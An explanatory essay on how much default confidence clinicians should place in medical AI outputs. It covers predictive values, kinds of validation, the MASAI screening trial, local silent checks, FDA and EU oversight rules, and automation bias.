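# How much confidence clinicians should place in medical AI by default: validation record, patients, data type and monitoring

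## What an AI output tells a clinician

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and clinical notes. The software returns a finding, such as a suspected fracture or a raised risk of sepsis, and in most uses a clinician decides what to do about it. How much the clinician should initially trust the finding depends partly on how often outputs of that kind are right, which varies widely, and partly on how people respond to answers from a machine.

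*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a hospital system where software checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients and less than 10% of those treated. A doctor who suspects a clot orders a CT pulmonary angiogram, in which injected dye turns the blood vessels white and a clot shows up as a dark gap. The software reads each scan as it joins the radiologists' queue and reports whether it shows a clot, yes or no. If the answer is yes, the scan moves to the top of the queue under a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark.

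Suppose a radiologist reviews several hundred images from a scan with an orange AI alert and cannot decide whether a dark spot in a small branch of a blood vessel is a clot or the result of badly timed dye. Blood thinners would treat a clot, but they can cause bleeding, and a patient without a clot would run that risk without any benefit. The radiologist has to decide how much weight to give the alert.

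A clinician's default confidence in an AI output is the probability they give to it being right before examining the case for reasons to depart from that probability. A radiologist who receives an alert can base this on how often similar alerts turn out to be right, even before opening the scan. The details of the case can then raise or lower the radiologist's confidence. For example, it should fall if the AI's heat map highlights an obvious blur in the image.

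### From accuracy figures to a probability

Testers score a diagnostic tool against a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether a patient has the disease, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or an expert panel's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool clears. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so reducing false alarms this way means missing more cases (Habibzadeh, 2025, *Diagnostic tests performance indices*).

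A radiologist who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient has a clot. Neither figure gives that probability, which is called the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the probability that a patient whom the tool clears has no clot. People easily confuse sensitivity with predictive value. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians gave a test's sensitivity when asked for its predictive value.

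Bayes' rule gets from one to the other, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.15 is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of disease after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number by which the output multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition. It is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive output and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative one.

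*Deep learning for pulmonary embolism detection on computed tomography pulmonary angiogram* (Soffer, Klang and colleagues, 2021), for example, pooled five studies and found a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.88/0.14, about 6.3, for an alert and 0.12/0.86, about 0.14, for a negative output. Suppose that 15% of scanned patients have a clot, close to the 15.8% of 1,202 patients in a study described in *Applications of artificial intelligence in computed tomography imaging for phenotyping pulmonary hypertension*. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.176 by these ratios gives odds of 1.11 after an alert, a probability of about 53%, and odds of 0.025 after a negative output, a probability of about 2.4%.

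Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients, 150 have a clot, and the tool flags 132 of them and misses 18. It also flags 119 of the 850 patients without a clot. In total it raises 251 alerts, of which 132, or about 53%, are correct.

So a radiologist who read the 88% as the chance of a clot would be badly overconfident, though the alert is still useful because it more than triples the probability the patient started with. A negative output is right nearly 98% of the time, but answering "no clot" for every one of these patients would be right 85% of the time. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes the name "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as an all-clear without knowing how often the tool misses disease. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common the habit is, but it identifies a case that a default has to cover, because the grey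 mark is also an output with its own probability of being wrong.

Published accuracy is often a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a tool scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models but not much use for judging an alert, which comes from one threshold. Two of the models that Soffer and colleagues reviewed had nearly the same AUROC, 0.93 and 0.95. At the reported operating points, the first had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 76.5%, and the second had 87.3% and 90.2%. If 15% of patients have clots, an alert from the first model is right about 42% of the time and an alert from the second about 61%.

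### Where the figures come from

All of this takes the sensitivity and specificity as given, but the kind of test that produced them matters a good deal. A tool may have passed any of the following tests.

| Kind of test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Internal validation: developers score the model on data from the same source they used to build it | Whether the model has learned more than the quirks of its training data |
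| External validation: testers run the finished model on patients from another place or period | Whether accuracy carries over to that new group |
| Reader study: clinicians read a fixed set of past cases, with the tool and without it | Whether the tool changes readers' accuracy or speed in test conditions |
| Silent trial: the tool runs on current patients in its intended setting, and its outputs stay hidden from staff | Accuracy on live data, at no risk to care |
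| Prospective study in use: clinicians see the outputs while researchers record what follows | How the tool alters decisions, timing and further tests in practice |
| Randomised trial: chance decides which patients or clinicians get the tool | Whether using the tool causes better care or better outcomes than going without |

Vendors and journals call a tool "validated" after almost any kind of evaluation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that the label is unhelpful and arguably misleading, because it shows that someone did a study but not how the model performed. They also show that a weak test can overstate performance. Using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, they built many models to predict death within 28 days and tested each on the same patients used to build it. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7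 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. Internal validation is supposed to correct for this, but some methods do it poorly. For instance, randomly splitting one dataset in half does not make the halves independent.

Reader studies have a different weakness in their choice of cases. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*, compared radiologists with and without AI on scans from 50 patients, all of whom had a clot. These scans can reveal missed clots, but not how often the tool would flag a clot in a patient who has none, so they cannot be used to calculate specificity or a likelihood ratio.

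A silent trial comes closest to answering the radiologist's own question, since it can run on the hospital's own scanners and current patients. It is a form of local validation, which means testing a model on the patients, equipment and records of the hospital that will use it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, say hospitals can also use the silent period to choose thresholds and see whether the tool fits into the working day. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool in Britain's National Health Service that began with a silent trial, and the results helped staff configure it and prepare its safety documents. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials. Nearly all reported technical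 measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical truth on site.

Most rankings of medical evidence put randomised trials at the top, and they belong there for deciding whether a hospital should use a tool. Accuracy alone does not settle that question. Schmuelling and colleagues followed a lung-clot tool after a hospital introduced it and found no significant improvement in how soon reports reached the treating doctors or how soon patients received blood thinners. But a trial can show that patients do better with a tool without showing how often its alerts are right. A clinician's default confidence should rest on accuracy figures from similar patients, which a modest silent trial may supply when a large randomised one does not.

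### An output in a setting

The illustration above used old figures, from studies that were all retrospective and mostly at high risk of bias. Products now on the market do better. In *Performance of FDA-Approved AI Algorithms in Detecting Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, DePry, Parmar and colleagues (2025) pooled six studies, covering 9,102 scans, of tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. With these figures in the same calculation, and clots still in 15% of patients, about 90% of alerts are correct.

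The individual results don't support a default of 90% for every FDA-cleared lung-clot tool, because they vary even for the same product. Five of the six studies tested Aidoc. On 411 scans at one institution, it had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 95.0%, so an alert would be right about 74% of the time. On 3,316 scans at another, the figures were 96.8% and 99.9%, so an alert would be right about 99% of the time. Both estimates assume the same share of patients with clots, and a different share would change them.

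Some of the gap may come from how the studies scored the software. The smaller study compared its answers with the original radiology reports, while the larger one used the consensus of two radiologists who didn't know the software's answer. Reports can miss clots; in another of the six studies, radiologists had initially missed 15.6% of them. If the software finds a clot that the report missed, that correct finding counts as a false positive in a study that relies on reports.

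A default level of confidence applies to a particular output in a particular setting, not to a product such as Aidoc as a whole. For example, a positive output from a given version of Aidoc, at its current threshold, on one hospital's scans of patients with suspected clots, has a default, even if nobody has worked it out.

### What clinicians do with it

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which supplied much of the vocabulary in this area, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In medicine, reliance is what a clinician does with an output, such as a probability: follow it, adjust it or ignore it. Reliance often doesn't match trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but have to use it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's ratings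 of their own trust do not show whether they rely on AI at the right moments.

Over-reliance is following an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting one that is right. Lee and See give an example of each from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and some paper-mill operators refused automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also happen without it. If 90% of alerts are right and nothing in the scan contradicts this one, following it is sensible, but it will still be wrong one time in ten.

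Reliance on AI is hard to measure because a clinician can agree with an output without having relied on it. A radiologist who reports a clot after an alert may have seen the clot unaided. Von Felten and colleagues therefore follow a scheme that records a person's judgement before and after the AI's advice, and counts only the cases where the first judgement differs from the advice. Hospital records seldom contain that first judgement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that radiologists agreed with 84% of positive outputs and 97% of negative ones, but how much of that agreement was reliance is unknown.

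"Calibration" also has two meanings here. Collins and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its stated risks match what happens. For example, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The lung-clot tool with the orange alert shows no percentage, so its users have no stated risk to check. A clinician is well calibrated when their confidence in a tool matches how often it is right. This is possible even with a badly calibrated model, if the clinician learns, for instance, that patients given a 60% risk usually have a risk closer to 30%.

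### What the default depends on, and who should set it

A clinician's confidence in an AI output should depend on four things: the tool's validation record, how it is monitored, the patients, and the task and data together. The validation record includes what kind of test was done and what the testers took as the truth. Monitoring matters because accuracy can drift as patients, equipment, practice or the software change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how hospitals watch for this drift in routine use. Confidence also depends on whether the patients resemble those in the tests and how many of them have the disease. As an example of the effect of task and data, *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) reports that a commercial tool built to find unsuspected lung clots found only 65.6% of them on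 scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons.

There is less agreement about who or what should turn these inputs into a default. Some would rely on published trials, so that a tool with strong randomised evidence starts with high confidence wherever clinicians use it as the trials did. Advocates of local checks would place little confidence in a tool until the hospital has tested it on its own patients, and would withdraw that confidence if the testing stopped. Others distrust any general figure and want the clinician to judge each output by the image, the explanation and any uncertainty the software reports. Some would have the hospital fix the tool's role in advance, such as sorting the queue or acting as a second reader, with rules for when staff may act on its output, so that much less depends on how far the radiologist trusts each alert.

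## Two views that rest confidence on testing: published trials or local checks

Some doctors and philosophers would base a clinician's default confidence in an AI tool on the strength of the published evidence for it, without requiring anyone to explain how the software reaches its answers. Doctors already often prescribe treatments that nobody can fully explain. They gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without knowing exactly why it helps. They rely on these drugs because patients who took them did better.

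The idea that confidence should rest on testing comes from evidence-based medicine, which puts the results of well-run trials ahead of expert opinion and biological theory. The philosopher Alex London has applied it to AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes his argument that the causes of disease are so poorly understood that opaque decisions are already common in medicine, and that careful testing is often a better guide than the theory meant to explain the result. For decades, for example, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials then showed that smaller operations worked as well.

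*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the choice between thorough evaluation and explainability a false one, because a hospital can ask for both. That is fair advice for someone buying software, but a clinician often has to act with only one of the two. If London is right, a well-tested tool that gives no explanation deserves more confidence than an untested tool that gives one.

This standard, if applied strictly, would lower confidence in much medical AI. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* cites software that picks embryos for fertility treatment from time-lapse video. Clinics introduced it before any randomised trial had compared its choices with embryologists'. Someone who holds AI to the standard for drugs would place little default confidence in such software, however high its reported accuracy.

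### The MASAI trial

The best example of the evidence these advocates want is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the programme's standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support.

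In the AI group described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but could see the software's marks on suspicious spots only after finishing their own reading. Transpara also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

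The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and some are cancers the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

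| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Few medical AI tools have evidence as good as the results of this trial. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

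The result for interval cancers is weaker than some accounts suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), for example, reported a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test.

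The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so the groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screen. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) exposes women to treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

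For a clinician deciding how far to believe an output, the main limitation of MASAI is that it tested a workflow. The sensitivity of 80.5% and specificity of 98.5% measure the combined performance of the software, the radiologists and their consensus meetings. A Transpara flag on its own is much less reliable. The software marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and despite their instructions the readers recalled only 38.9% of these women, about 255. Even if all 255 had cancer, fewer than four in ten flags would have led to a detected cancer.

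The researchers meant the score to change what readers expected to find, an effect Hernström and colleagues call "a beneficial bias". A low score should make a reader slower to call something a cancer, and a high score should make them slower to dismiss it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial that used AI differently. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any examination above a set score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised cancer detection by only 4–5%. They suggest that differences in software and workflow might explain why MASAI's gain was much larger.

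MASAI therefore gives clinicians good reason to follow its screening procedure. However, the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one country, most of its radiologists were experienced, and it didn't record race or ethnicity. Health services are already adopting AI-supported reading without waiting for trials that fill these gaps. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the trial confirms the role of AI-supported reading in the future of screening.

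### Why some statisticians say no model is validated

Suppose a screening programme in another country buys the same software and follows the same procedure. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) implies that nobody can know whether the software will be as accurate there until somebody checks. The paper covers prediction models of every kind, from simple risk scores to AI that reads images, and gives three reasons for this view.

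Patients differ between hospitals, even when the hospitals apply the same entry criteria. In a study of models that diagnose ovarian cancer, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. All the models had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres. Models generally do worse where patients are more alike, because the patients' scores are closer together, which makes it harder to tell the sicker patients from the rest.

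Measurements differ too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on hospital details, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from clues about how the hospital worked, which would differ at another hospital. Measurements that depend on doctors' judgment can also vary. Doctors often use a checklist called the Wells score to estimate the risk of a lung clot before ordering a scan. One item is whether another diagnosis is less likely, and doctors looking at the same patient often disagree about it.

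Their last reason is that patients and measurements change. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death from heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average estimate was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average estimate had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC did not steadily decline over those years, so it could still rank patients by risk even though its average estimate had grown to almost three times the death rate. A successful model can also look inaccurate if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the complication.

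A published validation therefore shows how a model performed at one place and time. Van Calster and colleagues still see some value in such studies. Consistently good performance at dozens of varied sites would reassure them, but they would still advise a hospital to test the model locally before using it.

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further and propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model before using it and keeps testing it afterwards. They complain that researchers usually choose external validation datasets because the data are easy to get, not because they match the patients the model will serve. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model after testing at three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to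 0.64. Epic has since said it will tune a new version to each hospital's patients.

Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on tests from hospitals with similar patients, because nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. They also doubt that models that draw on how a hospital delivers care can be equally accurate everywhere, and question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. The shorter version of their paper, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that clinicians at different hospitals may act differently on the same output, which a test on another hospital's data cannot capture.

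### A local check, step by step

A hospital considering software to detect lung clots on CT scans should first confirm that the installed software behaves like the version that others tested. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. PACS-AI is a system for running imaging AI inside hospitals, and its developers supply ten sample examinations with each model so that a hospital can check whether it gets the same outputs as they did.

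The hospital then runs the software silently on its current patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that this captures the local mix of cases and scanners, which old data may not reflect. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, did this for six months with a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that researchers compared the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual lengths of stay. A child's length of stay is on record after discharge, but to check results for lung clots, someone has to determine which patients had them.

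Suppose the software runs silently on 650 scans and flags 100 of them. Reviewing all 650 would take too long, so the hospital reviews the 100 alerts and a random 100 of the other 550 scans. If it reviewed only the alerts, it would never find a clot the software had missed. The sample has to be random because the hospital would learn little about ordinary cases if staff picked the memorable ones.

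The hospital's own radiology reports are a poor reference standard, since they miss some clots. A better method is to have two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's answer, and a third settle any disagreements. Even experts may disagree. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and were unanimous on only 52.

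Say the reviewers confirm 70 of the 100 alerts and find no clots in the 100 scans without an alert. The best estimate is that 70% of alerts at this hospital are correct, but another 100 alerts would give a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 70% gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for samples of this size, gives 60% to 78%.

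The formula doesn't work for the scans without an alert, because a count of zero would give a standard error of zero. The hospital can instead calculate the highest miss rate (the share of negative outputs that are wrong) that is still plausible after finding no misses in 100 scans. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a miss rate of 3% is still plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, the hospital would have to review 300 negative scans and find no clots.

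If 3% of the 550 scans without an alert showed a clot, the software would have missed about 16. It found 70, so its sensitivity could be as low as 81%, even though the reviewers found no missed clots.

The hospital can now compare its results with the published ones if it allows for how common clots are among its own patients. The reviewers' findings suggest that about 11% of those scanned had one. At that rate, the pooled sensitivity and specificity that DePry and colleagues found for FDA-cleared tools imply that about 86% of alerts should be correct. The upper end of the interval for the hospital's own alerts is only 78%. Something about this hospital or this version of the software is making the alerts less reliable, and its radiologists should start from a confidence of about 70% in each alert.

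The hospital still has to decide what to do about it, and should agree on the rules for that decision before anyone sees the results. It might raise the threshold and run the test again, use the software only to sort the queue, or go ahead and tell its radiologists that about three in ten alerts are false. No official guidance settles these choices. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that methods for silent testing vary widely and are not standardised. Under recurring local validation, the hospital would also repeat the check at intervals, because accuracy can drift.

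### What each side says to the other

People who rely on published trials reply, with good reason, that most hospitals are too small to learn much from their own data. If a small hospital reviewed 20 alerts and found 14 correct, the estimate would again be 70%, but the interval would run from 48% to 85%. That is too wide to separate a mediocre tool from a good one, and a hospital that acted on it might reject software that a large trial had shown to work. Van Calster and colleagues themselves suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, usually those with the disease. If 11% of scanned patients have a clot, that means 900 to 1,800 scans. Breast screening requires far more patients, because cancer is rarer among the women screened. Doctors diagnosed it in about 7 of every 1,000 women in MASAI, so a programme would need to screen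 roughly 14,000 women to reach even 100 cancers, and then wait two years for the interval cancers to appear.

Clinicians also don't act on alerts during a silent check, so it can show how often the alerts are right but not whether radiologists dismiss the false ones or whether patients do any better. In MASAI, readers dismissed most of the extra-high-risk flags. A silent test of Transpara would have recorded many false alarms without showing how well readers would filter them.

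Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, support local testing but acknowledge that it takes money, skilled staff and enough patients. They cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, in which only 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those serving poorer areas were less likely to do either. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* also found shortages of staff, money and data. If clinicians place little confidence in a tool until their hospital has tested it, patients at these hospitals may go without tools that would help them.

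Advocates of local checks reply that a drug acts on the body, which works in much the same way from one hospital to the next, while AI also depends on each hospital's scanners, records and staff habits. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a critic of London's position who says that such differences can badly damage a model's performance even "in another hospital in the same city". Comparing AI to a laboratory test doesn't support relying on trials alone either, because US rules require a laboratory to verify a manufacturer's accuracy claims on its own equipment before it reports results for patients.

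The MASAI trial gives some support to the case for local checks. The makers of Transpara had set its scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score from 1 to 10, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. The score determines which women get a second reader, so this share matters even though the difference doesn't mean that the software was less accurate in Sweden. At another site, well over a tenth of examinations could score 10, and the extra second readings could use up much of the time saved. A programme could measure its own share in a few weeks, without waiting for biopsy results.

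Trials are also slow. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara from April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. A hospital that buys a newer version has to assume that the results still apply. Even Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, the field's best trial, told ecancer that health services should introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously, since its effects may vary between regions and over time. That monitoring would provide local data only after adoption, while recurring local validation would also require some beforehand.

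I find both objections largely right, and they apply to different tools.

A lung-clot detector raises enough alerts for a mid-sized hospital to check its accuracy within months, and that accuracy is known to vary between sites, so the hospital has little excuse for relying on published figures alone. In breast screening, cancers are rare and it takes two years to learn whether a reading was correct, so no single hospital can improve much on MASAI's estimates. Its local checks will mostly be simpler, such as tracking the spread of scores and the share of women recalled.

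For hospitals that cannot afford even a modest check, Bielick and colleagues suggest that vendors supply ready-made testing tools, that governments pay for shared facilities, or that the hospital use AI only for common conditions where the evidence is good. If none of these is possible, they question whether the hospital should use the tool at all. Similar hospitals could also pool their data. PACS-AI makes this easier because the same software can run on several hospitals' archives without patient data leaving the building. Pooling would give a small hospital a much narrower interval, but the estimate would be an average over all the hospitals. To apply it to its own patients, the hospital would have to assume that it resembles the others, and Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody has a validated way to measure that.

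## Two views that look elsewhere: judging each output or fixing roles in advance

Trials and local checks both measure average performance, which may not apply to the next patient. Many doctors therefore hold that a clinician should judge each output on its merits and never rely mainly on the software. Others think people are bad at checking a machine that is nearly always right, so they want the hospital to decide beforehand which cases go to the software alone, which go to a clinician alone, and which need both.

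### Judging each output

In October 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors. They said such claims diminish physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

One good reason to defend that expertise is that clinicians have information the software lacks. Lung-clot software analyses the scan, but the doctor may also know that the patient has a swollen leg and had a hip operation last week, or that a clot two years ago left scars that could look like a new one.

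Facts like these can greatly change how likely an alert is to be correct. With the pooled accuracy that DePry and colleagues found for FDA-cleared tools, an alert multiplies the odds of a clot by about 51. Suppose two patients get the same alert, and before the scan their doctor put the chance of a clot at 3% for the first and 40% for the second. If the software is equally accurate in both patients, the alert raises these chances to about 61% and 97%. A radiologist who applied the general figure of 90% to both would be too confident about the first patient's alert and not confident enough about the second's.

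The other main argument is about responsibility. If the doctor has to answer for a decision, it seems wrong for it to rest on a machine whose reasoning the doctor couldn't examine. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

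Clinicians who judge each output on its merits still need a default level of confidence, especially in hard cases. A radiologist who can plainly see a clot can easily judge the alert but doesn't need it. When a dark spot could be either a clot or badly timed dye, the radiologist can't tell from the image, and the main reason left to lean towards the alert is that such alerts are usually right. A heat map might help, but whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong outputs has to be tested in experiments. The doctor with two patients also needed the tool's accuracy figures, because nobody can adjust a probability without a starting point.

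### How the law expresses this view

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
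- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is close to the case-by-case view. Software that meets all four conditions can reach hospitals without prior FDA review, so the clinician's own review replaces the regulator's.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance recommends what developers should disclose to meet the fourth condition. The software or its labelling should name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. This description should be detailed enough for clinicians to judge whether the test patients resemble their own and whether accuracy is untested or uneven in some groups. The output should include a note of anything unusual about the case, such as missing or corrupted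 data.

Most of these disclosures describe the software's general record. They would help a clinician set a default level of confidence, but they can't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Only details about the individual case, including how the software applied its logic to that patient, could show that.

Under the guidance, the FDA does not accept that software for urgent, critical decisions meets the fourth condition, independent review, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its advice. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency draws this line because it thinks automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

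Lawyers for developers criticize this limit. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. Another firm, Covington, points out that the agency has never defined "time-critical" and has not directly addressed how AI products could meet the four conditions. Cooley's complaint about the evidence is a fair criticism of the FDA's document, but researchers have since tested for automation bias in doctors. Cooley's point about urgent decisions also supports the limit, because if much of medicine is urgent, clinicians often lack the time that independent review requires.

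The lung-clot tool falls outside the exemption whatever its makers disclose, because it analyses images. The FDA regulates it as a device.

The European Union pursues a similar goal differently, through an AI Act that places duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems. The law firm Freshfields confirms that AI in medical devices remains fully within those rules. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires developers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

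Clinicians can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, if a hospital doubles its radiologists' caseload, they will be more likely to over-rely on AI, even if the developer's manual warns against it. The Act does go beyond awareness in one area, remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 contains no such rule for medical AI.

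None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An unchanged lung-clot tool that a private hospital buys in 2027 might never have to comply with Article 14. The rules could also change again before they take effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make the EU's device rules the main framework for medical AI.

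### Fixing roles in advance

Several researchers doubt the assumption behind both laws that a clinician with the right information and the freedom to disagree will catch the software's mistakes. Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues have written on the limits of clinicians' vigilance, and Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have argued for separating the roles of doctors and AI. The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky have studied how to design the collaboration between the two.

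Vigilance is hard to keep up when mistakes are rare. At the accuracy that DePry and colleagues found, with clots in 15% of patients, the software would clear about 846 of every 1,000 scans and miss a clot in 11 of them. A radiologist checking the cleared scans would find one mistake in roughly every 75. The other 74 checks would confirm the software's result, and each would make the next feel a little less necessary. A radiologist who stopped checking carefully would seldom learn of a missed clot, since it may come to light only if the patient gets worse.

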